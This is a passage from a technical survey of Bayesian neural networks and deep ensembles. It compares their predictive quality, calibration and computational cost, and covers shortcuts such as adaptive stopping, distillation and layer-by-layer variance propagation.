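The variational network counts as two networks in memory because it has twice as many parameters as a single network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this doubling of parameters as a drawback of the method, along with slower training and prediction.

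With ten passes of a VGG16, the ensemble clearly outperforms variational inference. If the engineer can train only once, the ensemble is reduced to a single network, and the variational samples do better (0.184 versus 0.223). If memory is limited to two networks, variational inference and an ensemble of two score the same, but the ensemble needs a fifth as many passes.

The variational network can still use less compute overall than the ensemble of two, because it needs one fewer training run. Ashukha and colleagues trained each VGG16 for 400 passes through 50,000 images. Training on an image takes about as much compute as three forward passes, since computing the gradient takes roughly twice as long as the prediction. One run is therefore equivalent to about 60 million forward passes. The ensemble saves eight passes per prediction, so it makes up for its extra training run after 7.5 million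 predictions. At one image per second, that would take about 87 days.

A single large network can beat an ensemble that uses more computation or lose to one that uses less, depending on the architectures. In a convolutional network, computation grows with the square of the number of filters per layer, so a VGG16 with about 3.2 times as many filters would use as much computation as ten passes through the standard one. Ashukha and colleagues did not train this wider VGG16, but they did test other architectures. A single ResNet-110 nearly matches the ten-member VGG16 ensemble with less computation than one VGG16. The WideResNet, which uses about as much computation as 17 VGG16 passes, does better than an ensemble of 34 VGG16s, which scores about 0.137. Ten ResNet-110s do better still, reaching 0.112 with about half the WideResNet's computation.

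Taking latency into account could change the ranking again. Ten samples or ten ensemble members can run in parallel if ten processors are free, but the layers of a single network must run one after another. A ResNet-110, with its 110 layers, may therefore take longer than a VGG16 even though it does less arithmetic.

### How many ensemble members the samples are worth

An improvement of 0.04 in NLL is hard to judge on its own. Ashukha and colleagues therefore introduced the deep ensemble equivalent, the size of the smallest deep ensemble that predicts as well as a given method. If a method m with k samples has a calibrated log-likelihood of $\mathrm{CLL}_m(k)$, meaning its log-likelihood at its own best temperature, then

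$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ens}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

To compute the equivalent ensemble size, they trained 128 networks of each design on CIFAR-10 and another 128 on CIFAR-100, for a total of 1,024, plus 50 on ImageNet. They measured the average score of ensembles of each size and interpolated linearly between sizes. If ensembles of three and four networks had NLLs of 0.170 and 0.160, for example, a method with an NLL of 0.165 would be equivalent to an ensemble of 3.5 networks.

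| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 samples | CIFAR-10, 100 samples | ImageNet, 10 samples | ImageNet, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1.0 | 1.1 | – | – |
| Laplace | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variational inference | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SWAG | 2.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Cyclical SGLD | 2.6 | 10.5 | – | – |
| Snapshot ensemble | 4.7 | 33.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The CIFAR-10 columns are for VGG16 and the ImageNet columns are for ResNet-50. Cyclical SGLD is a stochastic-gradient sampler that repeatedly raises its step size to push the chain into a new region, then lowers it to let the chain settle. A snapshot ensemble uses a similar schedule without SGLD's added noise and saves one network per cycle.

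On CIFAR-10, 100 variational samples are equivalent to fewer than three separately trained networks, and 100 dropout samples are equivalent to hardly more than one. Methods that stay in one region of weight space level off early, while methods that keep moving to new regions continue to improve. Drawing more samples cannot close this gap for variational inference, because the approximate posterior causes it. Even for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, where averaging clearly improved on temperature scaling, 100 variational samples are equivalent to only 2.4 networks.

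The deep ensemble equivalent measures predictions only on familiar inputs. It also cannot fall below 1, so a method that does worse than a single network gets the same score as a single network. The measure also depends on how well the ensemble's members were trained. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots scored as well as 100 separate networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect this happened because the separate networks needed longer training.

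The comparison leaves out training, where the samplers have an advantage. Cyclical SGLD collects three samples in each cycle of 50 epochs (passes through the training data), so 100 samples take about 1,700 epochs. Training 10.5 separate VGG16s takes 4,200. The sampler therefore needs about 60 percent fewer training epochs, but it takes 100 passes per prediction instead of 10 or 11. Ashukha and colleagues found that methods that save several networks from one training run took between half and a fifth as many epochs to train as an equally good ensemble, but could need up to 25 times as much computation for prediction.

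They also found that test-time augmentation lowered NLL more than variational sampling did with the same number of passes. Test-time augmentation runs one network on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image and averages the results. On ImageNet, ten copies lowered the NLL of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 0.938 to 0.851, while ten variational samples on the original image reached only 0.923. Drawing a new weight sample for each copy also gave 0.851, so weight sampling did not improve on augmentation alone. With 50 copies, the single network reached 0.805, the same as a ten-member ensemble on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the VGG16 reached an NLL of 0.174 with ten copies, again better than with ten variational samples.

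These comparisons are from 2020, and samplers have improved since, but the baseline is still demanding. A BNN has to outperform an ordinary network given the same number of passes, as well as one given a single pass.

### One larger network instead of an ensemble

If ensembles beat posterior samples, their size alone may explain it. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe et al.) tests whether an ensemble has any advantage over a single network that performs equally well on familiar data.

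Their most direct comparison was between an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and one WideResNet-18-4, a wider version of the same network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected by the same procedure. They also tended to outperform a single ResNet-18 on the same images. Their per-image reductions in Brier score relative to that network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles or two single networks of similar quality.

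Abe and colleagues ran a broader test on 137 networks trained for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Among single networks, the relationship between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones was almost exactly linear. An ensemble more robust than its accuracy on familiar images predicts would lie above that line. The four-member ensembles lay on it, and the coefficients of the lines for ensembles and single networks differed by at most 1 percent. The ensembles showed no advantage in NLL, Brier score or a squared version of calibration error either. Ensembles of different designs and averages of dropout samples did no better.

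Disagreement between the members was less informative than it seemed, too. Let $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ measure the uncertainty of a prediction. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} U(p_i) + \sum_k v_k$$

For the cat photograph, the three networks' own uncertainties average 0.365 and the variances sum to 0.175. Together they make up the averaged prediction's uncertainty of 0.54. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles disagree almost equally on a shifted image and on a familiar one that leaves each member equally uncertain. Disagreement rose under shift only because the individual networks became less certain, which can be measured with a single network.

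These results seem to contradict the finding of Ovadia and colleagues that doubling the filters of a single network did not make it match an ensemble under shift, but they can both be true. A network with twice the filters takes only about as much computation as four ordinary networks, and their ensemble had ten. Doubling the filters also did not guarantee that the larger network was as good as the ensemble on clean images, a condition that Abe and colleagues imposed.

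The 2022 experiments also provide limited evidence about computational cost, because Abe and colleagues matched the models on performance, not computation. They acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. All their shifted images belonged to classes in the training data, so the near-identical disagreement doesn't rule out an advantage in detecting objects from unfamiliar classes, a task on which ten separate Llama chains did much better than one.

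### A large network with a small partner

Ensembles have become harder to run as networks have grown, and a second fine-tuned copy of a large pretrained model doubles the computation while adding little diversity. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) instead pairs the large model with a much smaller one of a different design. In one example, the large network needs 15 billion operations per image and has 84.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while the small one needs 1.6 billion and has 79.7 percent. Running both takes 11 percent more operations than running the large one alone.

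The combined logits are a weighted sum:

$$z = a\,z_{\text{large}} + b\,z_{\text{small}}$$

Fitting $a$ and $b$ to minimize NLL on held-out data takes seconds. Suppose they are 0.8 and 0.3, and the large network's logit for "cat" is 1.0 higher than its logit for "dog", which gives "cat" a probability of 73 percent. If the small network's logit is 2.0 higher for "dog", the combined margin for "cat" falls to 0.2, or 55 percent. If it is 2.0 higher for "cat", the combined probability rises to 80 percent. The label is "cat" in both cases, but the lower probability flags the first prediction for checking. If the small network adds no useful information, its weight is near zero and it does little harm.

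In tests on five image benchmarks, the pairs were consistently more accurate than the large network alone when the small network added at least 10 percent to the computation. The pairs separated correct from incorrect predictions better even when the small network added almost no computation. This separation also improved when Zhou and colleagues kept the large network's labels and took only the uncertainty from the pair, so the pairs' higher accuracy does not fully explain the improvement. With unweighted averaging, very unequal pairs often did worse than the large network alone. ECE hardly changed, because temperature scaling had already calibrated the large networks.

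The smallest possible increase for a fully Bayesian network is from one pass to two, which doubles the computation. A different, smaller network can evidently provide useful disagreement with a tenth of the computation of one pass. Zhou and colleagues tested only image classification, so we don't yet know whether the method works for language models or regression.

### The case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer argue that modern samplers have overtaken ensembles. Their clearest example is a small regression task, predicting the noise made by an aircraft wing section with a network of three hidden layers of 16 units each. Ensembles needed 35 members to match the predictive density of one chain of 1,000 samples, and on ten processor cores the ensemble of 35 took longer to run. Using ten chains improved the predictive density further.

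The chain comes out ahead in this comparison on running time, but each prediction takes 1,000 forward passes against the ensemble's 35. The difference hardly matters here because the network has only about 700 weights. The 1,000 passes take about 0.7 million multiplications, around a thousandth of what one ResNet-18 needs for a small photograph. The comparison may not favour 1,000 samples for a large network.

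Some of the evidence for the argument comes from Sommer and colleagues' Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles, which start one chain from each member of a deep ensemble. The weights move at constant speed, and the slope of the posterior and a little random noise change only their direction. Each chain takes 60,000 steps, including the warm-up, and every step needs exactly two gradient calculations, so the running time is predictable. On the larger datasets, the method sampled about eight or nine times faster than the No-U-Turn Sampler.

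The next table compares the method with its starting ensemble on four regression datasets. Predictive density is the average log density the model assigns to the true value, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Density: ensemble | Density: sampling | Typical error: ensemble | Typical error: sampling | Minutes: ensemble | Extra minutes for sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing noise | 0.024 | 0.612 | 0.309 | 0.206 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
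| Bicycle hire | 0.390 | 0.645 | 0.251 | 0.236 | 5.67 | 5.40 |
| Proteins | −1.024 | −0.750 | 0.742 | 0.702 | 12.37 | 19.50 |
| Yachts | 1.623 | 2.859 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Sampling improved both the density and the root-mean-square error on every dataset. Sommer and colleagues put the total time at roughly twice the ensemble's, which is right for bicycle hire but too low for the other datasets. For yachts, it was five times the ensemble's. The difference is larger at prediction time, because keeping 100 or 1,000 samples per chain means each prediction takes 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as the ensemble's.

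Classification results were more mixed. A small convolutional network on MNIST had an NLL of 0.129 with sampling and 0.179 as an ensemble. On film reviews, the NLL of one attention-based network improved from 0.562 to 0.481, but another had an NLL of 0.544 either way, so the additional passes did not help.

For larger networks, Sommer and Rügamer collect results from several papers. On CIFAR-10, a sampled ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights had an NLL of 0.26 and 91 percent accuracy, compared with 0.30 and 90 percent for a deep ensemble. For a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained on ten classes of ImageNet, NLL improved from 0.99 to 0.77 while accuracy stayed at 77 percent. Both results come from a companion paper, *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), which also reports that sampling outperformed variational inference and the Laplace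 approximation on the ResNet-18.

However, the ResNet-18 figures are low for CIFAR-10. In Ashukha and colleagues' tests, one temperature-scaled VGG16 reached an NLL of 0.223 and 94 percent accuracy with a single pass. That network was trained with data augmentation, which samplers often omit, and this may well explain the difference. Sampling may be better under the same restricted training, but an engineer can use augmentation and would then get better predictions from one ordinary network.

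Two of Sommer and Rügamer's other examples compare many forward passes with one, so they can't show that posterior samples beat an ensemble of separately trained networks. In the first, a sampled convolutional network with 73 million weights had an NLL of 0.31 on CIFAR-10, against 0.56 for stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from late in training into one network. The second is the Llama 3 result from Duffield and colleagues.

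Sommer and Rügamer call prediction the key practical bottleneck once sampling is efficient. It can take up to 1,000 times the resources an ordinary network needs, even with parallel passes. Their case for large networks therefore depends on compressing the samples without losing most of the benefit.

### Evidence for cheaper approximations

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about sampling. They fitted networks to 500 noisy points from the curve $\sin(10x)\,x^2$ and compared the No-U-Turn Sampler with variational inference that treats the weights as independent. They varied the width from 20 to 2,000 units and the depth from one to six layers, and measured the error of the average prediction and the coverage of the intervals.

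With one hidden layer, sampling gave more accurate predictions at every width, but its intervals for the underlying curve were too narrow, and variational inference had better coverage. In deeper networks, the sampler was no longer more accurate or failed to improve, while its running time with six layers was 15 to 30 times as long as with one. When Sheinkman and Wade trained on the middle of the curve and tested on its ends, the sampled networks became so overconfident that their intervals contained almost none of the true values.

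A faithful sample from a posterior should not lose uncertainty in this way, and Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the chains failed to explore the posterior. If so, the result is evidence against one way of running a sampler rather than against the exact posterior. Sommer and Rügamer recommend addressing this failure by starting many chains in parallel from trained networks.

Variational inference had a separate, serious failure in wide networks with sigmoid units, which squash their input into the range from 0 to 1. The networks' predictions stayed close to the prior's regardless of the data. This is a known mathematical consequence of treating the weights as independent in very wide networks with such units, so drawing more samples would not help. The failure did not occur with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero.

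Sheinkman and Wade also combined several variational fits, either with equal weights or by stacking, which chooses weights to give the best expected predictions on new data. The combinations were about as accurate as sampling and took much less computation. This result, like the deep ensemble equivalents, suggests that covering several regions of the posterior roughly can be as good as exploring one carefully.

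Results from one application in chemistry favour ensembles over variational inference. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, predicted the energies of atomic structures and, for one dataset, the forces on the atoms. Chemists train networks to replace exact quantum calculations, which are slow, but they need a warning when a structure is too unfamiliar for the network's prediction to be reliable. The data covered 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide and 7,165 small organic molecules, and all the networks had two hidden layers of 15 units.

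Deep ensembles did better than the BNNs on most measures of accuracy and uncertainty, both with all the titanium dioxide data and with a fifth of it, and they needed less computation to run. The BNNs were competitive or better on calibration error and on the energies of the organic molecules. Farris and colleagues' results agree with Ashukha and colleagues' ranking, though the task was very different. They tested only variational BNNs, so their results provide little evidence about the samplers that Sommer and Rügamer favour.

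### Why the comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics. Sommer and colleagues measure predictive density, which rewards both accurate mean predictions and predictive distributions of appropriate width. Sheinkman and Wade leave it out because a higher score need not mean a better approximation of the posterior or a smaller prediction error. A sampler can therefore do well on one paper's metrics and badly on the other's.

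The gain in density score can be split roughly into a part from smaller errors and a part from better forecast widths. If every forecast were a normal distribution of the right width, dividing the typical error by r would raise the density score by ln r. For wing noise, sampling cut the error from 0.309 to 0.206, which accounts for 0.41 of the 0.59 gain. For proteins, the smaller error accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.27 gain, so most of it came from better widths. Rescaling the ensemble's widths on held-out data might recover some of that part without extra passes, much as temperature scaling does for a classifier.

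A long chain can explore the posterior of a network with 700 weights fairly thoroughly, and running 1,000 copies of the network takes very little compute. With millions of weights, the posterior is harder to explore and each copy takes a lot of compute. The largest advantages for sampling over ensembles at equal running time come from small networks, while the clearest evidence for ensembles at equal numbers of passes comes from large image classifiers.

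Researchers also tend to measure computation in ways that favour their preferred method. Comparisons of fitting time favour samplers, which can draw hundreds of networks after one training run, while comparisons of forward passes favour ensembles, whose members differ more from one another, so fewer are needed. Suppose a sampler saves ten training runs of 60 million passes each but needs 100 passes per prediction where an equally good ensemble needs ten. The sampler uses less computation in total until about 6.7 million predictions. A research group analysing a few thousand molecules will never make that many and should use the sampler, while a busy photo service could exceed that number within a day and should train the ensemble.

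## Getting the same average with fewer forward passes

A BNN with a fixed budget of 100 samples runs the network 100 times for every image, even when the first ten samples all agree. Engineers can use fewer passes by stopping early on easy images, compressing the set of samples, calculating the average with a formula, or sampling only the last part of the network. A shortcut may predict the same labels as the full average but be less well calibrated or worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so each property should be tested separately.

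### Stopping when the decision is settled

Denoodt and Hess draw samples one at a time and stop when further samples are very unlikely to change the decision. Their method needs an approximate posterior, a tolerated error rate α and a maximum number of samples. The decision it returns has a statistical guarantee unless sampling reaches that maximum.

After t samples, the method has a lower bound $L_{t,k}$ and an upper bound $U_{t,k}$ on the exact average probability $m_k$ of each class k. Ordinary confidence intervals would be unsafe here. A 95 percent interval misses the true value 5 percent of the time at any single check, and repeated checking gives it many chances to miss. The method therefore uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct together with high probability:

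$$P\bigl(L_{t,k} \le m_k \le U_{t,k}\ \text{for all } k \text{ and } t\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The bounds come from an imaginary betting game. For each candidate value of $m_k$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the candidate is wrong. If the candidate is right, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 0.05, we can rule out a candidate once its gambler has 20 units. With several classes, the same threshold applies to a weighted average of the gamblers' money, so with 100 classes and equal weights, a single gambler may need almost 2,000 units. To tighten the bounds further, the method keeps the tightest ones found so far and uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, so a high lower bound for "cat" reduces the upper bounds for the other classes.

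The stopping condition depends on what the user needs:

| Decision | Sampling stops when |
|---|---|
| Which class is most probable | the leader's lower bound is above every rival's upper bound |
| All the class probabilities, to within ε | no bound is further than ε from the current average |
| Whether any class has a probability of at least q | some lower bound reaches q, or every upper bound is below q |

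Suppose the current averages are 0.60 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", with bounds of 0.48 to 0.71, 0.20 to 0.41 and 0.04 to 0.18. The label is settled, because the lower bound for "cat" (0.48) is above the upper bound for "dog" (0.41). The probabilities are not yet known to within 0.05, because the lower bound for "cat" is 0.12 below its average. No class can reach 0.8, but "cat" could still end up above or below 0.5.

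Denoodt and Hess tested only the rule for choosing a class. They used 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a ResNet-18 with a Laplace approximation over all its weights, and a cap of 200 samples. Updating the bounds is slow compared with a forward pass, so they checked the rule at only eight points, starting at 16 samples. The reference label for each image came from a separate average of 1,000 samples.

| Budget | Average samples | Seconds per image | Same label as the reference |
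|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30 | 0.125 | 98.4% |
| Adaptive | 48.6 | 0.253 | 99.8% |
| Fixed | 136 | 0.566 | 99.8% |
| Fixed | 200 | 0.813 | 99.8% |

The adaptive rule takes 0.253 seconds, including 0.055 seconds to calculate the bounds, which is less than half as long as the smallest fixed budget with the same agreement. The saving varies by image, since half the images needed at most 24 samples, but a quarter needed at least 183, and 10.1 percent reached the cap without a guarantee. A car that must react within half a second would gain little, because its hardest images would still take about 0.8 seconds.

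A label that agrees with the average can still be wrong. The trained network is 79 percent accurate, so the average probably mislabels about one image in five, and the adaptive rule reproduces those mistakes. Replacing 30 fixed samples with the adaptive rule changes the labels of at most 1.8 percent of images, mostly near ties, so accuracy probably changes by much less. The comparison also omits the original trained network, which might give nearly the same labels in one pass.

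The test provides no evidence about calibration, unfamiliar inputs or attacks. If an attacker has pushed the exact average towards the wrong class, the rule will confidently return that class. Stopping when one class pulls ahead also tends to overstate its lead, which could slightly harm calibration. The rule for the full set of probabilities would be safer, but it may need many more samples. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the samples vary, requires about 1,660 samples to estimate 100 probabilities to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The betting bounds adapt to the variance and should need fewer when the samples agree.

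### Thinning a chain and compressing its samples

Thinning a chain to every j-th sample divides both storage and forward passes by j, and it loses little when neighbouring samples are strongly correlated. If the correlation shrinks by a factor ρ with each step, neighbouring samples in the thinned chain have a correlation of $\rho^j$. For a chain of 1,000 samples, the formula for effective sample size gives:

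| Samples kept | Effective size, ρ = 0.82 | Effective size, independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 76 | 100 |
| 50 | 48 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the correlated chain, keeping 100 of the 1,000 samples saves 90 percent of the passes and reduces the effective sample size by only 23 percent. Under the 1/S rule, this loses about 0.3 percent of the possible gain in Brier score, and the loss would be 0.9 percent even if the samples were independent. Thinning does more harm when the user needs rare predictions, because a set of ten samples would usually miss them.

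Sommer and Rügamer prefer thinning's alternative, a compression step that would choose and weight samples according to what they contribute. Suppose a chain has 900 samples in one region of weight space and 100 in another, and predictions vary little within each region. Keeping every hundredth sample gives about nine networks from the first region and one from the second. Two networks, one from each region, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, would give nearly the same average in two passes instead of ten. Weighting could also correct for a chain that had spent too long in one region.

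This remains a research programme more than an established method. Sommer and Rügamer cite early work on sequential tests for deciding when to stop collecting samples, and on generative models trained to produce new sets of weights. They also call for public collections of posterior samples for comparing compression methods.

### Training one network to imitate the average

Distillation moves the averaging from prediction to training. In Bayesian Dark Knowledge, a 2015 method by Balan and colleagues, a single student network learns to reproduce the averaged predictions of many sampled networks. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average $\bar p$ to the student's prediction $s$ over a set of inputs:

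$$\min_w \sum_x \sum_k \bar p_k(x)\,\ln\frac{\bar p_k(x)}{s_k(x;w)}$$

The student then needs one set of weights and one forward pass. Distillation worked well for calibration in Shihab and colleagues' test on shifted data, but it transferred adversarial robustness poorly to Vadera and colleagues' student.

Distillation also discards the disagreement between samples, because the student learns only their average. Like any single network, the student can flag unfamiliar inputs by predictive entropy but not by mutual information. Its entropy is reliable only where it has learned to match the average, and it trains only on inputs the engineer chose.

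In *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Wang, Vicol and colleagues (2018) keep the disagreement between posterior samples by distilling the weights instead of the predictions. They train a generative adversarial network on weight sets collected with SGLD. Its generator turns random noise into a complete set of classifier weights. Its discriminator is trained to distinguish generated weight sets from real ones, and its feedback improves the generator. At prediction time, the engineer generates as many weight sets as needed and averages their predictions.

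The generated samples detected unfamiliar inputs almost as well as the original SGLD samples. With mutual information as the score, a classifier trained on MNIST reached an AUROC of 0.996 on pictures of letters using the generated samples, compared with 0.997 using the SGLD samples and 0.870 using dropout. Wang and colleagues made the unfamiliar images five times as intense because ordinary networks already did well on the unscaled ones, so the test is better evidence that the generator preserves the SGLD result than that sampling is necessary.

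Detection of adversarial examples worsened more. For FGSM attacks on one SGLD sample, the SGLD average detected the altered images with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the generated samples. Under PGD, the scores were 0.85 and 0.83. These attacks target neither the averaged prediction nor the detector, so the high scores don't establish robustness against an attacker who knows the whole system.

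Distilling the samples into a generator saves some storage but no forward passes. If the generator's last hidden layer has h units, its output layer has h connections and a bias for each classifier weight, so it takes up about as much storage as h + 1 classifiers. With 20 hidden units, the generator had 1.67 million parameters, 21 times the classifier's 79,510. Its samples eventually matched 50 stored SGLD samples, reducing storage by a factor of about 2.5. Generating each weight takes about 20 multiplications, while using it once in a fully connected layer takes one. Generating new weights for every image would therefore take much more arithmetic than classifying the image.

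### Calculating the spread without samples

A formula can replace random sampling if the approximate posterior is Gaussian. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, treat the network as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. The logits then have a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the trained network's output, and the variance of each logit is the $g^\top\Sigma g$ from the discussion of shifted inputs. Calculating the mean and variances takes one forward pass and a gradient for each class.

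This shortcut can also improve the predictions. The usual curvature calculation for a Laplace approximation already treats the network as linear in its weights, so Immer and colleagues argue that prediction should do the same. When weights are drawn from the resulting Gaussian, the original nonlinear network's predictions often fit the data poorly. Using the linearised network largely avoids this problem.

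Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoid the gradients by passing a mean and a variance through each layer. If a unit's inputs $a_i$ and weights $W_i$ are independent, the unit has mean $\sum_i \mathbb{E}[W_i]\,\mathbb{E}[a_i]$ and variance

$$\sum_i \Bigl(\mathbb{E}[a_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[W_i] + \mathrm{Var}[a_i]\bigl(\mathbb{E}[W_i]^2+\mathrm{Var}[W_i]\bigr)\Bigr)$$

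plus the mean and variance of its bias. Suppose one input has mean 1 and variance 0.04, and its weight has mean 2 and variance 0.01. The other input has mean 0.5 and variance 0.01, and its weight has mean −1 and variance 0.04. The unit's value then has mean 1.5 and variance 0.19.

The next step replaces the nonlinear function with its tangent at the mean. A ReLU passes positive values unchanged, so in this example the mean and variance stay the same. At the last layer, a standard approximation converts the logits' means $\mu_k$ and variances $v_k$ into probabilities:

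$$p \approx \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mu_k}{\sqrt{1+\pi v_k/8}}\right)$$

The effect resembles temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input. In a two-class problem with a mean logit of 2, a logit variance of 0 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a variance of 4 lowers it to 0.78.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a vision transformer, with a posterior over the attention layers in its last two blocks. They timed it on an Nvidia H100 processor, one image at a time:

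| Posterior and prediction method | Milliseconds | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, 50 samples | 190.8 | 0.099 | 0.520 | 0.114 |
| Laplace, linearised in the weights | 17.2 | 0.107 | 0.499 | 0.081 |
| Laplace, layer by layer | 4.4 | 0.087 | 0.426 | 0.017 |
| Variational, 50 samples | 207.9 | 0.134 | 0.568 | 0.047 |
| Variational, layer by layer | 4.4 | 0.083 | 0.451 | 0.023 |

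An ordinary pass took 3.7 milliseconds, so the layer-by-layer method adds only 16 percent to the running time. Its better scores cannot come from removing Monte Carlo error, because the sampled results levelled off by 50 samples. Part of the improvement probably comes from an extra number that Li and colleagues fitted on held-out data to rescale its variances. They do not describe a similar adjustment for the sampled predictions, and the table does not include an ordinary network with temperature scaling, which would also need only one fitted number and one pass.

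The method did worse on language. On two yes-or-no tasks with GPT-2, an older language model, its NLL was 0.694 and 0.706, both slightly worse than the 0.693 from giving each answer a probability of one half. Evidence about unfamiliar inputs is limited, and neither of the two tests involves an attacker. A small network's NLL on rotated digits was close to that of Laplace sampling. The vision transformer's entropy histograms for CIFAR-10 and house numbers were clearly separate, but Li and colleagues give no AUROC for that test.

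The tangent is least accurate near a bend in the nonlinear function. If a ReLU's input has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.44, the tangent method gives an output of zero with no variance, although about 41 percent of sampled inputs would be positive. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) instead uses the probabilistic forward pass, an earlier method that calculates the mean and variance of the ReLU's output exactly for a Gaussian input. In this example, the mean output is 0.13.

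On a small convolutional network for digits, the probabilistic forward pass had 98.9 percent accuracy, compared with 98.7 percent for sampling, but its AUROC for detecting clothing was lower, at 0.966 compared with 0.986. Klein had to multiply the variances by 0.4 before prediction. In an artificial case with strong disagreement between samples, the Gaussian approximation preserved total uncertainty but underestimated mutual information by 44 percent, so a threshold chosen for sampled mutual information would need adjusting.

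### Sampling only the end of the network

If all the random weights are in the last layer, the rest of the network needs to run only once per image. Let f be the sampled part's share of the computation in a full pass. The cost of S samples, measured in full passes, is then

$$C(S) = (1-f) + Sf$$

A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 has 512 features entering its last layer and 100 classes, so the layer takes 51,200 multiplications out of roughly 560 million. With S = 50, the other 49 samples add about 2.5 million multiplications:

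| Sampled part | Share of a full pass (f) | Cost of 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the ResNet-18 | 0.009% | 1.004 passes |
| Last two of 12 equal blocks | 16.7% | 9.2 passes |
| Whole network | 100% | 50 passes |

Making only the last layers random saves time only if the software reuses the output of the earlier layers. In Li and colleagues' test of a last-layer Laplace approximation, sampling took 188.7 milliseconds, about 50 times as long as one ordinary pass. The program apparently reran the whole transformer for every sample, when it could have avoided nearly all of that work by storing the last layer's inputs. Their main timing test, where only the last two blocks were random, has the same problem, so part of the speed advantage over sampling in that test comes from inefficient sampling code.

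The position of the sampled weights matters as much as their number. Low-rank adapters add few weights, but if they are in every layer of a language model, a new sample changes the computation from the first layer onwards. A subnetwork spread across all the layers has the same problem. *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a more compact kind of posterior, in which all the weights move together:

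$$\theta = \theta_0 + Vz$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the trained network, V is a fixed matrix and z contains only K random numbers. Each extra sample requires storing K numbers, but generally still needs a full forward pass because V can change weights throughout the network.

The Llama 3 experiment of Duffield and colleagues is better suited to sharing computation between samples, because the random weights were close to the output. Each chain must rerun only the sampled block and the large output layer after it, which together account for about a tenth of the model's computation per word. Ten chains would require the computation of about 1.9 forward passes instead of ten. The experiment also gave a strong out-of-distribution result, so sampling near the output can be useful when the samples come from separate chains.

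Sampling only the last layer has often preserved less robustness than sampling the whole network, as in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on corrupted images. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a last-layer posterior had an NLL of 0.541, compared with 0.426 for a posterior over the attention layers. They attribute the lower NLL to the wider posterior, but they had also fine-tuned more of the attention-layer network, which raised its accuracy from 85.3 to 87.9 percent.

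Training the last layers to disagree can help. Klein describes repulsive last-layer ensembles, which attach several output layers, or heads, to one shared network and add a loss term that pushes the heads' predictions apart on unlabelled images outside the training data. In results by Steger and colleagues that Klein reproduces, one version had an ECE of 1.0 percent on clear and ambiguous digits, compared with 5.0 percent for a deep ensemble of five networks. Its AUROC for telling clear digits from unfamiliar images was 0.994, compared with the ensemble's 0.990. However, DDU, a deterministic method that measures how unusual an image's internal features are, reached 0.998 with a single network.

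### Latency and energy on hardware

Klein's timings on small ARM processors show how much a reported speed-up depends on the software. The next table gives the time in milliseconds to process a batch of ten images on a Cortex-A72, using a fully connected network and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. The last row is not a measurement but the first row multiplied by 30.

| Method | Fully connected | LeNet-5 |
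|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass, compiled | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Probabilistic forward pass, compiled | 0.74 | 10.0 |
| 30 variational samples in Pyro | 735 | 1,196 |
| 30 ordinary passes, compiled | 5.6 | 22.6 |

The probabilistic pass is 119 times as fast as sampling on LeNet-5, and Klein reports speed-ups of up to 4,200 times for single images. Avoiding 29 passes cannot explain speed-ups this large. The software also differed: Pyro, a general-purpose tool for probabilistic models, adds a lot of overhead, whereas Klein compiled the probabilistic pass for each processor. Compared with 30 compiled passes on the A72, the probabilistic pass would be about 2.3 times as fast for LeNet-5 and 7.5 times as fast for the fully connected network, not counting the time needed to draw the random weights.

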